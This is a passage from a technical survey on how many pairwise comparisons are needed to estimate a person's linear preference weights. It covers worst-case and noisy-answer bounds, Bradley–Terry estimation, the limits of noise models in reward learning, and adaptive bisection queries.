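*Robust 1-Bit Compressive Sensing via Binary Stable Embeddings of Sparse Vectors* (Jacques, Laska and colleagues, 2015) uses a similar covering argument to prove a stronger guarantee. The guarantee holds for every possible w* at once, so an analyst can draw one list of pairs and use it for everybody. With ten features and an error of 10°, the paper's formula gives about 2,670 comparisons.

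Narrowing everybody's weights to a given precision takes more comparisons than narrowing one person's, because someone's weights will lie in the largest cell. With two features, the largest arc has an expected width of 57° after 9 comparisons and 9.4° after 99, compared with 36° and 3.6° for the arc containing a given person's weights. After n comparisons, the largest arc's expected width is (π/n)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), which shrinks more slowly than 1/n by a logarithmic factor. For random pairs, a better proof therefore could not remove the logarithm from the guarantee of Jacques and colleagues.

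### Why the error cannot fall faster

With three features, 100 planes divide the weight vectors into at most 9,902 cells, according to the cell count that Rosen and Ura quote. The answers to 100 comparisons therefore give at most about 13 bits of information about the weights.

Jacques and colleagues turn this kind of count into a lower bound on the error. They show that n planes make at most (2en/d)^d cells, where e ≈ 2.718. An analyst who sees only the answers can have at most one estimate per cell. For every person to be within r of their estimate, caps of radius r around the estimates must cover the sphere, and each cap covers a share of roughly r^(d−1). The number of cells grows only like (n/d)^d, so r can't shrink faster than d/n. Their exact statement is that the worst error is at least

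d / (2en + 2d^(3/2)),

measured as the straight-line distance between vectors of length one.

This bound holds for any estimation method and any list of pairs fixed in advance. It does not cover choosing questions based on earlier answers, which can be exponentially faster. For ten features and 1,000 answers, the bound is about 0.1°, while the corner count shows that random pairs usually bring the whole set within about 5°. The two results agree on the rate but leave a wide range for the actual error.

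### From wrong predictions to wrong weights

Learning theorists usually bound the share of new comparisons that an estimate gets wrong. For a linear rule through the origin, the standard result is that

n = O((d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε)

answers are enough for every weight vector that fits them to have an error rate of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. (Here δ is a probability, not an angle.) *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) gives it in this form. It holds for every distribution of independent pairs, including those with no near ties.

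The proof replaces caps with cells. Imagine drawing 2n comparisons and splitting them at random into two halves. A weight vector with an error rate above ε will probably make at least εn/2 mistakes in the second half. If it fits the first half perfectly, all its mistakes must have landed in the second, and the chance of that is at most 2^(−εn/2). The 2n comparisons divide the weight vectors into at most (2en/d)^d groups that give the same answers, so the union bound needs only one term for each group. The chance that any bad vector fits all n answers is then at most

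2 (2en/d)^d 2^(−εn/2).

With ten features, this guarantees an error rate of at most 1/18 after about 4,200 answers, again with 95% probability. If difference vectors are equally likely to point in any direction, an error rate of 1/18 corresponds to an angle of 10°, for which 501 answers were enough. The guarantee requires more answers because it covers every distribution.

Ge and colleagues, who apply this result to pairwise comparisons, quote it without the factor log(1/ε). According to Balcan and Long, the original 1989 result includes that factor, and whether an efficient algorithm could avoid it in general was a long-standing open problem. They remove it for log-concave distributions with mean zero. For these distributions, on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε answers are enough for every vector that fits, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Their proof follows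 the estimate as the data arrive in growing batches. Early answers eliminate the worst vectors, and each later batch is likely to contain enough borderline pairs to eliminate those that are only slightly wrong.

A low error rate does not guarantee a small angle between the estimated and true weights. In the earlier example where free time varies only a tenth as much as pay, the estimate could be 45° off even with a guaranteed error rate of 5%.

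Turning a bound on the error rate into a bound on the angle θ requires one of the density conditions described earlier, which make the disagreement probability at least cθ for some constant c. An error rate of ε then limits the angle to ε/c, so the angle also falls in proportion to d/n.

### When few features matter

These results are discouraging when d is large. For the 4,096 numbers in a LLaMA 7B embedding, the covering argument requires about 1.3 million comparisons to bring the error within 10°. An analyst needs far fewer if most weights are zero, even without knowing which ones.

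Suppose only s of the d weights are non-zero. The covering argument then applies separately to each set of s features, using caps in s dimensions. This multiplies the number of caps by the number of such sets, which is at most (ed/s)^s. The union bound depends only on the logarithm of the total, so d is replaced by a term of order s log(d/s), plus s times a logarithm that depends on the accuracy.

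For example, there are about 8 trillion ways to choose five features out of 1,000. The covering argument then requires about 2,160 answers to bring every feasible vector with five non-zero weights within 10°, compared with about 291,000 without the sparsity assumption.

The factor log(d/s) comes from having to find the features that matter. Since each answer has two possible values, the analyst needs at least 43 answers to identify five features out of 1,000. *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* notes that on the order of s log d comparisons are necessary under any isotropic log-concave distribution, and proves the same for mixtures of log-concave distributions, even with a margin.

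Checking every set of s features is not practical, though. In 2011, Plan and Vershynin gave a linear program that instead looks for the weights with the smallest total absolute value among those that fit the answers. For a fixed accuracy, it needs on the order of s log²(d/s) comparisons. It also works when a few weights are large and the rest are small rather than exactly zero. But they note that no method can then guarantee an error below order √((s/n) log(d/s)), so halving the error takes about four times as many answers rather than twice as many.

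The answers alone don't make the feasible set smaller in a sparse problem than in a non-sparse one. Weight vectors with many non-zero entries still fit the answers, and the analyst excludes them only by assuming that w* is sparse. If many small weights together matter to the person, that assumption excludes w* too.

### Hyperplane tessellations

Mathematicians study the same problem as a *hyperplane tessellation*, the division of a set by planes into cells. The set K contains the directions that the analyst considers possible, and each cell contains the directions that give the same answers. Classical work on random tessellations concerns one cell, such as the one containing a given point, or statistics of the cells. In 2013, Plan and Vershynin instead sought a property that holds for all cells at once.

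A tessellation is δ-uniform if, for every two directions in K, the share of planes that separate them is within δ of their angle divided by π. No plane separates two directions in the same cell, so every cell is at most πδ across. Uniformity also lets an analyst compare two people directly. If they disagree on 20% of the questions, their weights are about 36° apart.

Measuring the share of disagreements to within δ is a stronger requirement than small cells. The number of comparisons needed for small cells grows like 1/δ, because a single disagreement is enough to separate two directions. Measuring the share is like estimating a percentage in a poll, which takes a sample of order 1/δ².

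The number of planes also depends on the size of K, which Plan and Vershynin measure by its *mean width* W(K). This is the expected value of the largest |g·v| among the vectors v in K, where g is a standard normal vector. The square of W(K) acts as an effective dimension, and is about d when every direction is possible, of order s log(d/s) for sparse weights, and at most of order log N for a list of N candidates. This is why sparsity, or a short list of candidates, can replace d in the earlier bounds.

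Plan and Vershynin proved that order δ⁻⁶W(K)² random planes are enough for a δ-uniform tessellation, and conjectured that the right number is δ⁻²W(K)². Later work narrowed the conjecture to planes with Gaussian directions. In 2025, *A resolution of the Gaussian hyperplane tessellation conjecture on the sphere* refuted that version by constructing, for every small enough δ, a set for which order δ⁻³W(K)² planes are necessary and sufficient. At δ = 0.01, this is 100 times the conjectured number, ignoring constants. The construction also shows that an upper bound by Oymak and Recht cannot be improved for sets in general.

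The counterexample has little effect on the usual preference problems. Oymak and Recht had already shown that order δ⁻²W(K)² planes are enough when every direction is possible, and Jacques and colleagues had proved the same dependence on δ, up to a logarithm, for sparse weights. The slower rate comes from special sets, made by projecting a convex set onto a sphere with one more dimension, so it could matter to an analyst whose prior knowledge confines the weights to an unusual set. The counterexample also does not rule out a δ⁻² rate for planes drawn in some other way, which the 2013 conjecture allowed.

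### A slower rate for expected utility

Chambers and colleagues obtain a much slower rate for a person who compares random lotteries over d prizes. The weights are the values of the prizes, scaled to sum to zero and have length one. The person may make mistakes but chooses the better lottery with probability at least 1/2 + C|u|^k, where u is the difference in utility between the two lotteries and C and k are constants. The analyst picks the weights that contradict the fewest answers.

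If the lotteries are uniformly distributed, they prove that the number of comparisons needed for an error of η is at most of order

η^(−(8(d−1)+4k)) log(1/δ),

where δ is the chance of failure. They add that this can be rewritten as an error of order n^(−1/d), but the two statements do not match. With k = 0, which includes error-free answers, solving the formula for η gives n^(−1/(8(d−1))). For three prizes, halving the error would take 8 times as many comparisons under the stated rate and 65,536 times as many under the formula. Yet because the three values sum to zero and have length one, their direction lies on a circle, as in the two-feature case, where halving the error took only twice as many.

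Most of this difference comes from one step in the proof. The general theorem of Chambers and colleagues requires on the order of 1/r(η)² comparisons, where r(η) measures how much less often the person's answers agree with weights at least η from the true ones than with the true weights. For k = 0, r(η) is at least a constant times the smallest disagreement probability among those wrong weights.

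The proof bounds that probability from below using two small balls of lotteries, each with radius η²/(10d), chosen so that the true and wrong weights disagree whenever one lottery comes from each ball. A random lottery falls in a given ball with probability of order η^(2(d−1)), so a random pair has one lottery in each ball with probability of order η^(4(d−1)). Squaring this gives the exponent 8(d − 1).

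The region of disagreement is much larger than these two balls. Uniform lotteries have a log-concave distribution, so the lemma of Balcan and Long implies that the disagreement probability is at least a constant times η. Putting this into the general theorem gives on the order of 1/η² comparisons, or an error of order n^(−1/2), for any fixed number of prizes. The exponent's dependence on d therefore comes from the crude two-ball bound, not the weak assumptions.

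Those assumptions account for the remaining gap between n^(−1/2) and 1/n. When answers may be wrong, one contradiction doesn't rule out a weight vector, so the analyst has to compare how many answers each vector contradicts. The shares of contradicted answers have random variation of order 1/√n. If the person's choices also approach coin flips near a tie, with k = 1, the same calculation gives n^(−1/4).

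In return, the analyst doesn't need to know how often the person makes mistakes on each pair or how the pairs were drawn. The general theorem also gives a rate for non-linear preferences if the class of permitted preferences has a finite *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of comparisons for which preferences in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For linear utilities, the VC dimension is at most the number of features.

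## What errors in the answers take away and add

When answers are error-free, w* is always in the feasible set, but a single mistake can permanently remove it. Suppose the person in the job example answers the first two comparisons correctly but then mistakenly refuses to give up a point of free time and a point of commute for an extra point of pay. The analyst keeps only the remaining weight vectors in which pay counts for no more than the other two features combined. This region looks more precise than the correct one because it covers 1/24 of the triangle instead of 1/8, but it does not contain w*.

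A later correct answer can then empty the set. Under the true weights, 10 more points of pay are worth more than 11 more points each of free time and commute. That preference requires a pay weight of at least 11/21, or about 0.52, and no remaining vector has a pay weight above 0.5. The analyst can at least tell from an empty set that something is wrong. Even someone who errs on only 5% of comparisons has a 36% chance of answering 20 in a row correctly and a 0.6% chance of answering 100 in a row correctly.

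The analyst therefore has to replace the feasible set with a *confidence region*, built by a procedure that captures w* with a stated probability, such as 95%. A simple version keeps every weight vector that contradicts at most a fixed number of answers. Allowing one contradiction among the three correct job answers enlarges the region from 1/8 of the triangle to 7/24. This keeps w* in the region if any single answer is wrong, but it ignores that people usually make more mistakes on close pairs. A model of how often people make such mistakes can provide information that error-free answers lack.

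### Separation and maximum likelihood

In the Bradley–Terry model with a noise level of 1, the probability of an observed answer is 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)), where x is the difference vector pointing towards the preferred option. Multiplying these probabilities over all the answers gives the likelihood of w, and the maximum-likelihood estimate is the w with the highest likelihood. Liu and colleagues note that finding this estimate is a logistic regression on the difference vectors, which standard statistics packages can run.

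For the three correct job answers, however, the likelihood has no maximum. It is 0.16 at w*, 0.55 at 10w* and above 0.9999 at 100w*. All three utility differences are positive, a condition statisticians call *separation*, so lengthening the vector always makes the answers more probable.

If the difference vectors have full rank, a finite maximum-likelihood estimate exists exactly when no non-zero weight vector v has v·x ≥ 0 for every answer. If such a v exists, full rank ensures that v·x > 0 for at least one answer, so adding a positive multiple of v to any weight vector raises the likelihood, and no finite vector maximises it. If no such v exists, every direction contradicts at least one answer, and that answer's probability falls towards zero as the weight vector gets longer in that direction, so the likelihood peaks at a finite length. *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic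 regression* (2023) credits this condition to Albert and Anderson's 1984 work. *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate* (2018) describes answers that meet the condition as overlapping.

A non-zero feasible vector and a finite maximum-likelihood estimate therefore never exist for the same answers. Logistic regression needs contradictions to give a finite estimate, and it can take many more answers to get them than to reach full rank. Someone who flips a coin can give consistent answers by chance. For ten pairs of jobs with three features, at most 92 of the 1,024 answer patterns fit some weight vector, so coin flips produce separation at most 9% of the time. With twice as many comparisons as features, the same counting method gives a 50% chance of separation, provided the difference vectors have no special alignment. For a LLaMA 7B embedding, which has 4,096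 numbers, that is 8,192 comparisons.

More accurate answers make separation more likely. *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (2020) describes how, with many features and many answers, the chance of a finite estimate jumps from near zero to near one at a boundary. The boundary depends on the ratio of features to answers and on the strength of preferences relative to noise, but not on how the features are correlated.

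Analysts often avoid infinite estimates by penalising long weight vectors or limiting their length. Li and Xu warn that if the answers are separated, the penalty mainly determines the estimate's length in the unbounded direction. For any fixed list of pairs, they instead derive a number of answers large enough to make a finite estimate very likely without a penalty.

### What choice frequencies reveal

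Errors can add information about the weights. In the two-feature example with differences of +1 or −1, error-free answers could never distinguish the weights (1, 1/2) from (1, −1/2), but under the Bradley–Terry model the two vectors give different choice frequencies.

| Difference vector | Chance of accepting under (1, 1/2) | Chance of accepting under (1, −1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 81.8% | 62.2% |
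| (1, −1) | 62.2% | 81.8% |

About 54 independent answers to either comparison are enough to tell the vectors apart with 95% reliability.

More generally, if a person accepts x with probability p, then

w*·x = log(p/(1 − p)).

When the link function is known, each frequency gives a linear equation for the weights, so d linearly independent difference vectors determine all d weights. In the example, the equations are w₁ + w₂ = 1.5 and w₁ − w₂ = 0.5. Full rank is sufficient in this case, although the length of w is still measured relative to the noise. The analyst needs neither near ties nor the continuous feature in Manski's conditions.

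Errors make even dominated pairs informative. Suppose one job is better by three points of pay and one point of free time. A person who puts a weight of 1 on pay and 0 on free time chooses the worse job 4.7% of the time, while a person with the opposite weights does so 26.9% of the time. Ge and colleagues point out that noise with a known structure adds information to each comparison, contrary to the intuition that noise only makes learning harder.

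Too little noise can also make the weight vectors hard to distinguish. If both vectors in the example are ten times longer, the chances of rejecting (1, 1) are 0.00003% and 0.7%. The analyst then needs about 450 answers to distinguish them, because mistakes are rare. If the vectors are a tenth of their original length, most answers are close to coin flips and the analyst needs about 4,300.

### The bound for a known link

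Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound the error of the maximum-likelihood estimate ŵ. They consider only weight vectors of length at most B, so separation cannot make the estimate infinite. Let Σ be the average of xxᵀ over the n compared pairs. If Σ is invertible, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

√((ŵ − w*)ᵀΣ(ŵ − w*)) ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)),

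where C is an unspecified constant and γ = 1/(2 + e^(LB) + e^(−LB)). L is the largest length of any option's feature vector.

The left side is the root-mean-square error in the predicted utility differences of the compared pairs. Dividing by the square root of Σ's smallest eigenvalue, the smallest mean squared difference along any unit vector, gives a bound on the distance between ŵ and w*. If pay differences have variance 1 and free-time differences have a standard deviation a tenth as large, the smallest eigenvalue is 0.01. The bound then requires 100 times as many comparisons as it would with equal spreads. In the earlier table for error-free answers, the same change made comparisons that rule out (1, 0.8) only about six times rarer.

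The smallest eigenvalue can exaggerate the difficulty of finding the direction of w*. Suppose w* = (1, 1) and the two features have equal spreads with a correlation of −0.9. The smallest eigenvalue is 0.1, and its direction is (1, 1), the same as that of w*. An error along that direction changes the length of the estimate but not the tradeoff between the features. The tradeoff depends on the direction (1, −1), which has an eigenvalue of 1.9.

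A bound based on the smallest eigenvalue can also overstate the total error when only one feature varies too little. With ten features, suppose nine eigenvalues are 1 and the other is 0.01. Using the smallest eigenvalue for every direction makes the bound on squared distance proportional to 10/0.01 = 1,000. Li and Xu obtain a sharper result that depends on the sum of the inverse eigenvalues, after weighting each pair by the variance of its answer. Without those weights, the sum in this example is 109.

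The number γ is the variance of a yes-or-no answer when the utility difference is LB. It accounts for pairs whose answers are too predictable to carry much information. Raising LB from 1 to 5 reduces γ from 0.197 to 0.0066, so the bound requires nearly 900 times as many comparisons. The bound covers the worst case, in which every pair may be clear-cut.

Zhu and colleagues use the inequality to define a confidence region containing every allowed w close enough to ŵ in the norm set by Σ. The region is an ellipsoid, cut off where w would exceed the length limit B, and it is widest in the direction where the compared options differed least. If Σ is not invertible, they add a small positive number λ to each of its eigenvalues and λB² to the quantity under the square root. This keeps the region finite, but B determines its width in any direction where the compared options never differed.

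Ge and colleagues extend the bound to other known links. If F is the link function, they require

F′(z)² − F″(z)F(z) ≥ γ

for some positive number γ, which need not equal Zhu and colleagues' γ. This makes the logarithm of the likelihood curve downwards enough to keep the estimate near the truth. They state the condition for every z, but for the logistic link the left side is F³(1 − F), which approaches zero for extreme utility differences. It has to hold only for differences that can occur. With their features between 0 and 1 and weights that sum to one, these lie between −1 and 1. The left side is then at least 0.014 for the logistic link and 0.020 for the normal link in the Thurstone–Mosteller model.

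Errors also remove the guarantee that an analyst can learn to predict answers under every distribution of pairs. Ge and colleagues prove this by supposing that the two options in every pair are nearly equal in utility. With a utility difference of 0.01, a person picks the better option 50.25% of the time, and it takes about 108,000 answers to identify the majority choice with 95% reliability. They restore an efficient guarantee for prediction by requiring the distribution of pairs to meet density conditions like those described earlier.

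### From 1/n to the cube root

With error-free answers to suitable random pairs, the error in the direction of w* falls like 1/n. With a known link, it usually falls like n^(−1/2). Hsu and Mazumdar (2023), in *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression*, show how the noise level connects these rates. They draw difference vectors from a standard normal distribution and let β be the length of w*, which measures the strength of preferences relative to noise. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of answers needed to estimate the direction within ε is

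- d/(β²ε²) when β is at most 1
- d/(βε²) when β is between 1 and 1/ε
- d/ε when β is at least 1/ε.

For ten features and an error of 0.1 (about 6°), the number of answers needed under these formulas is 100,000 at β = 0.1, 1,000 at β = 1, 200 at β = 5, and 100 at β = 10 or more. Longer weight vectors worsen Zhu and colleagues' bound, but here they make the direction easier to learn because normally distributed pairs always include some near ties.

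Errors are common only in a narrow band, about 1/β wide, around the plane of exact ties. While the estimate is off by more than that, most pairs that could correct it lie outside the band and get reliable answers. Further precision has to come from pairs inside the band. A person with β = 10 makes mistakes on at most 8% of comparisons, and the analyst's error falls roughly like 1/n until it reaches about 0.1. After that, halving the error takes four times as many answers. The n^(−1/2) rate therefore eventually applies to anyone whose answers contain this kind of noise.

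Estimation error falls even more slowly if the analyst assumes only that errors in the answers have a median of zero. Manski's *maximum score estimator* chooses the direction that agrees with the most answers. Kim and Pollard showed in 1990 that this estimator's error falls like n^(−1/3) under regularity conditions, a result that Mukherjee, Banerjee and Ritov (2019) review in *Optimal Linear Discriminators for the Discrete Choice Model in Growing Dimensions*.

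A rough calculation explains the cube root. A direction at a small angle θ from w* predicts a different answer than w* on a share of pairs proportional to θ. These pairs are close to ties, so the probability that the person chooses the better option exceeds one half only by an amount proportional to θ. On average, the share of answers the wrong direction matches is therefore lower than the share w* matches by order θ². Chance can shift this difference by about √(θ/n), since only the pairs on which the two directions predict different answers affect it. The wrong direction becomes distinguishable when θ² exceeds √(θ/n), which happens once θ exceeds order n^(−1/3).

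The cube-root rate improves on the n^(−1/4) that the general theorem of Chambers and colleagues gave for the same kind of noise. At this rate, halving the error takes about eight times as many answers. The rate depends on where the wrong answers occur. If a person got 10% of pairs wrong regardless of how clear the choice was, the expected loss would be of order θ, and the same calculation would give a rate of 1/n.

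Some assumptions weaker than a known link but stronger than a zero median allow a faster rate than the cube-root rate of maximum score. Mukherjee and colleagues describe a method by Klein and Spady that works when the choice probability depends on the features only through w*·x, even if the analyst does not know the link. Its estimate of the direction is approximately normal in large samples, with an error of order n^(−1/2). Maximum score is therefore slower mainly because it allows the noise to vary between pairs in an unknown way. Horowitz's smoothed version also allows this variation and converges faster than maximum score, but only if the choice probabilities and feature distribution are smooth enough.

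Maximum score is also hard to compute. *Binary Classification with the Maximum Score Model and Linear Programming* (Horowitz and Lee, 2026) notes that finding the exact estimate is NP-hard in general, and that published calculations with modern solvers typically use only around 1,000 observations. Horowitz and Lee propose an alternative for features with finitely many values, which usually leave the weights partially identified. They estimate the majority choice for each difference vector, then use two linear programs to find the smallest and largest utility difference for a new pair that is consistent with those majorities. Widening this interval to account for sampling error gives a confidence interval that needs no link function.

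### How much depends on the assumed errors

The main objection to identifying preference weights from choice frequencies is that the identification may come from the assumed noise model rather than from the choices. If a person accepts (1, 1) 81.8% of the time and (1, −1) 62.2% of the time, the conclusion about w₂/w₁ depends on what the analyst assumes about the noise.

| Assumption about the errors | What the two frequencies reveal about w₂/w₁ |
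|---|---|
| logistic link, same noise for both pairs | exactly 1/2 |
| unknown increasing link, same for both pairs | between 0 and 1 |
| median of zero, noise may differ between pairs | between −1 and 1 |

The shape of the link has little effect here. A normal link gives a ratio of 0.49 instead of 0.50. If the person answers at random 10% of the time and otherwise follows the logistic model, the ratio is 0.52. The choice of link matters more for extreme frequencies. A 99.9% majority corresponds to a utility difference 3.1 times that of a 90% majority under the logistic link, but only 2.4 times under the normal link.

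Differences in noise between pairs are a more serious problem. The weights (1, −1/2) fit both frequencies if the noise level is 1/3 for (1, 1) and 3 for (1, −1). The second feature's weight can be negative only if the noise for (1, −1) is more than three times the noise for (1, 1). The analyst must rule out such a difference to conclude that the feature is good, and more answers to these two comparisons cannot help with that.

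Other comparisons can test the assumption that the noise level is the same throughout. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log odds of choosing one option over another, log(p/(1 − p)), equal the difference in their utilities, so the log odds of A over B and of B over C must add up to the log odds of A over C. If they do not, no set of utilities with a common noise level fits the frequencies. Passing the test does not prove that the noise is equal, because some differences in noise also produce log odds that add up.

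### Inattention and default answers

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, applies this objection to human feedback on language models. In Xing's model, the log odds of choosing one response over another are

η + βΔ,

where Δ is the difference in reward that the person would recognise after careful thought. The multiplier β represents attention and can differ from pair to pair. The default η is a tendency to choose one response for other reasons, such as its position or format.

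A 50–50 split can mean that two responses are equally good or that raters missed an important difference. If one of two medical answers contains a subtle dosage error, hurried raters may still choose it half the time. The Bradley–Terry model would then give both answers the same score.

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when most people answer every comparison correctly. In an example from Xing, responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and people compare each pair equally often. The frequencies below are for one version.

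| Pair | True difference | Attention β | Log odds | Choose the better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% |

The Bradley–Terry fit ranks B above A, because B's large majority over C outweighs A's small majority over B. The log odds fail the addition test, since 0.4 + 2.0 is not 0.4. Maximum score would give the right ranking here, because the order A, B, C matches all three majorities.

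A more flexible model cannot solve the problem using the choices alone. Xing proves that if defaults can take any value, every possible set of rewards fits the choice probabilities. If there are no defaults but attention can vary freely, the probabilities determine only which response in each pair is better, the same information that remains under the zero-median assumption. Defaults can also pass the addition test. If people favour responses in a familiar format by a fixed amount, that amount adds to the fitted reward.

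Lower attention means more answers are needed to find the better response, even when the analyst knows how low attention is. The number needed grows like 1/(βΔ)², so halving attention roughly quadruples it, and no number is enough if attention is zero.

Xing looks for failures of the addition test in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from two language models. The main analysis covers 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. A single score for each model could not account for about 4.2% of the variation in log odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where such scores existed. A difference this large would occur by chance in about 0.8% of cases. However, the misfit is small and weakens when ties count as half a win for each model. Xing acknowledges that pooling different prompts and people could cause it even if no voter was inattentive.

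A second dataset gives more direct evidence that noise varies between people. In 31,854 trials, 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, so the true difference was known. The effect of a given difference on the log odds was six times as large for some people as for others. The task was perceptual, and this variation could reflect eyesight or effort as well as attention. Still, the variation is larger than the threefold difference in noise that could reverse the sign of a weight in the ±1 example.

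### Answers that help separate utility from noise

Repeating a comparison improves the estimate of its choice frequency, but it cannot separate β from Δ. It also helps only if the answers are independent, because someone who remembers and repeats an earlier answer looks free of error. Repeated answers are more useful when different comparisons share an unknown noise level. If the two comparisons in the ±1 example have the same noise level, their log odds of 1.5 and 0.5 imply that w₁ + w₂ is three times w₁ − w₂, so w₂/w₁ is 1/2 whatever the noise level is.

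Response times can provide information that choices lack. In the bar experiment, people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference, while a single response time carried about 0.035 bits. Xing therefore recommends that annotation platforms release the decision times they usually record. Response times also depend on how hard a comparison is to judge, so they do not measure utility differences directly.

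The analyst could instead ask people how strongly they prefer an option. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) studies a model in which each prompt has its own noise level q, so the scale ambiguity arises separately for every prompt. The model gives each grade of preference a known strength m in units of reward and uses (Δ − m)/q as the input to the logistic function.

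If the values of this input are known, they determine q and the reward differences if and only if no numbers assigned to the responses reproduce all the strengths as differences. Suppose a person prefers A to B with strength 1, B to C with strength 1, and A to C with strength 2. Assigning 2, 1 and 0 to A, B and C reproduces these strengths, so the inputs don't determine q. If the strength for A over C is 1 instead, no such numbers exist. Adding the inputs for A over B and B over C, then subtracting the input for A over C, cancels the rewards and leaves −1/q. If the result is −0.5, q is 2.

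Strengths that add up perfectly therefore can't be used to find the noise level in this model. The theorem also assumes that the analyst knows the inputs to the logistic function and how much reward each grade represents, but a person's grades don't supply either. A single pair of responses is never enough to find the noise level, and most prompts in the training data used by Khorasani and colleagues have only one pair. Khorasani and colleagues instead fit a shared function that predicts q from the prompt, and they do not claim that it recovers the true noise level.

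To find the mean r and standard deviation s of a response's normally distributed utility, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* adds anchor questions about whether the response is above two fixed standards, τ₁ and τ₂. Let z₁ and z₂ be the values at which the standard normal distribution function equals the shares of judgements that put a response above τ₁ and τ₂. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s z₁.

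For example, if the standards are 0 and 2 and a response passes them 93.3% and 69.1% of the time, then z₁ = 1.5 and z₂ = 0.5, so its mean is 3 and its standard deviation is 2. The comparisons can then make these estimates more precise.

This requires people to apply the same standards to every response. The utilities behind their anchor answers and their comparisons must also have the same distribution. Preference datasets rarely include anchor questions, so the anchor labels came from scores given by another reward model or by language models. The estimated means and variances therefore depend partly on how well those scores represent human judgement.

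Asking people to choose the best of three options can reveal whether the errors in their utilities are correlated. Suppose someone finds jobs A, B and C equally good on average, but how good each one seems varies from day to day. A and B are at the same firm, so their utilities may move together as the person's opinion of the firm changes. Whether or not they do, the person picks each job in any pair half the time. When offered all three, the person picks each a third of the time if the utilities vary independently and by the same amount. If A and B are almost always equally attractive, the person picks C half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time.

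*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that this limitation of pairs is general. When utilities follow a joint normal distribution with unknown correlations, infinitely many combinations of means and correlations give the same pairwise choice probabilities. Best-of-three choices determine both the means and the correlations, up to the usual shift and scale. Correlations also make noise vary between pairs, because errors that two options share cancel when a person compares them.

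If the errors are independent and follow the standard extension of Bradley–Terry to several options, pairwise comparisons are enough to identify the rewards, and rankings of three or more options only add precision. Zhu and colleagues show that fitting such rankings directly gives estimates with lower variance in large samples than splitting them into pairs, as was done for InstructGPT.

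## Choosing which comparisons to ask

Once the feasible set is small, random comparisons waste most of a person's time, because the analyst could have predicted nearly every answer. Choosing each question based on earlier answers is much more efficient. With two non-negative weights, the possible directions form a 90° arc. A question whose boundary crosses the middle of the remaining arc halves it, whichever way the person answers. Ten such questions narrow the arc to 90°/1,024, or about 0.09°. Random comparisons would need about 4,000 answers to reach the same expected width.

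Suppose a person's weights are 0.55 for pay and 0.30 for free time, which is a direction 28.6° from the pay axis. To put a boundary at an angle β from that axis, the analyst asks whether the person would give up one point of free time for tan β points of pay. The first boundary is at 45°, so the analyst offers one point of pay, and the person accepts. The second is at 22.5°, so the offer is 0.41 points, and the person refuses. The third offer is 0.67 points, and the person accepts. After ten questions, the analyst knows that a point of free time is worth between 0.5444 and 0.5464 points of pay.

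This method is called bisection. No other way of choosing questions can guarantee a shorter arc, since each question splits the arc in two and the person's weights could lie in the longer part every time.

### More than two features

Ge and colleagues extend bisection to d features whose weights are non-negative and sum to one, which leaves d − 1 free dimensions. Their algorithm takes one dimension at a time and repeatedly cuts the feasible set halfway along it, until the set's width in that dimension is at most 2ε/√(d − 1). After it has done this for every dimension, the weights lie in a cube, and the algorithm returns the cube's centre, which is at most ε from every corner.

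Each cut has to be a comparison the person can answer. In the job example, suppose the analyst wants to know whether pay's weight is above some number c. Because the weights sum to one, it is above c exactly when w·x is positive for x = (1 − c, −c, −c). With c = 1/2, this is the familiar trade of gaining one point of pay and giving up one point each of free time and commute. With c = 3/4, the person gains one point of pay and gives up three points of each.

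The number of questions is of order d log(√d/ε). With exact halving and an error of at most 0.01, three features take 14 questions and ten take 72. Making the error ten times smaller adds only three or four questions per dimension. The choice of questions can matter more than their number, because an analyst who has to accept whatever pairs arrive may never learn the weights, as with Ge and colleagues' dominated pairs.

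Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles*, reach a similar count with a different method. They aim to find a person's favourite option without assuming a utility function, but for linear preferences one step of their method amounts to finding the direction of w*. They look for d − 1 trades, at right angles to each other, that leave the person nearly indifferent. Their estimate is the one remaining direction, which is at right angles to all of these trades.

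To find such a trade, the method starts with two trades at right angles to each other, one the person accepts and one they refuse. It asks about the trade halfway between them, uses it to replace whichever of the two got the same answer, and repeats. It then pairs the remaining direction in that plane with a new one and searches the plane they form. A final comparison shows which way the estimate should point. For ten features, the formula gives 91 questions for an error of 10° and 127 for an error of 1°. With random comparisons, reducing the error from 10° to 1° would take roughly ten times as many answers.

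Scheinberg and Xiong also prove a lower bound by considering the least helpful answers possible. If every answer leaves the larger share of the remaining directions, at least a fraction 2^(−t) of the sphere remains after t questions. A region that large cannot fit inside a small cap, so it must contain two directions more than 2^(−(t+1)/(d−1)) radians apart. People with those two weight vectors would have given identical answers. With ten features, 42 questions can leave two such weight vectors more than 2° apart, so no estimate could be within 1° of both.

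The lower bound is of order d log(1/ε), while their method needs order d log(d/ε) comparisons. Ge and colleagues' count also becomes d log(d/ε) when error is measured between vectors of length one. The bounds have the same order when ε is smaller than about 1/d, but a gap remains when there are many features and the answer is rough.

### Cutting through a centre

Working through one dimension at a time is easy to analyse, but it doesn't account for the shape of the feasible set. We can instead pick a point in the middle of the set and ask a question whose boundary passes through it. If that point is the centroid, the set's centre of gravity, the answer removes at least about 37% of the volume, whatever the number of features.

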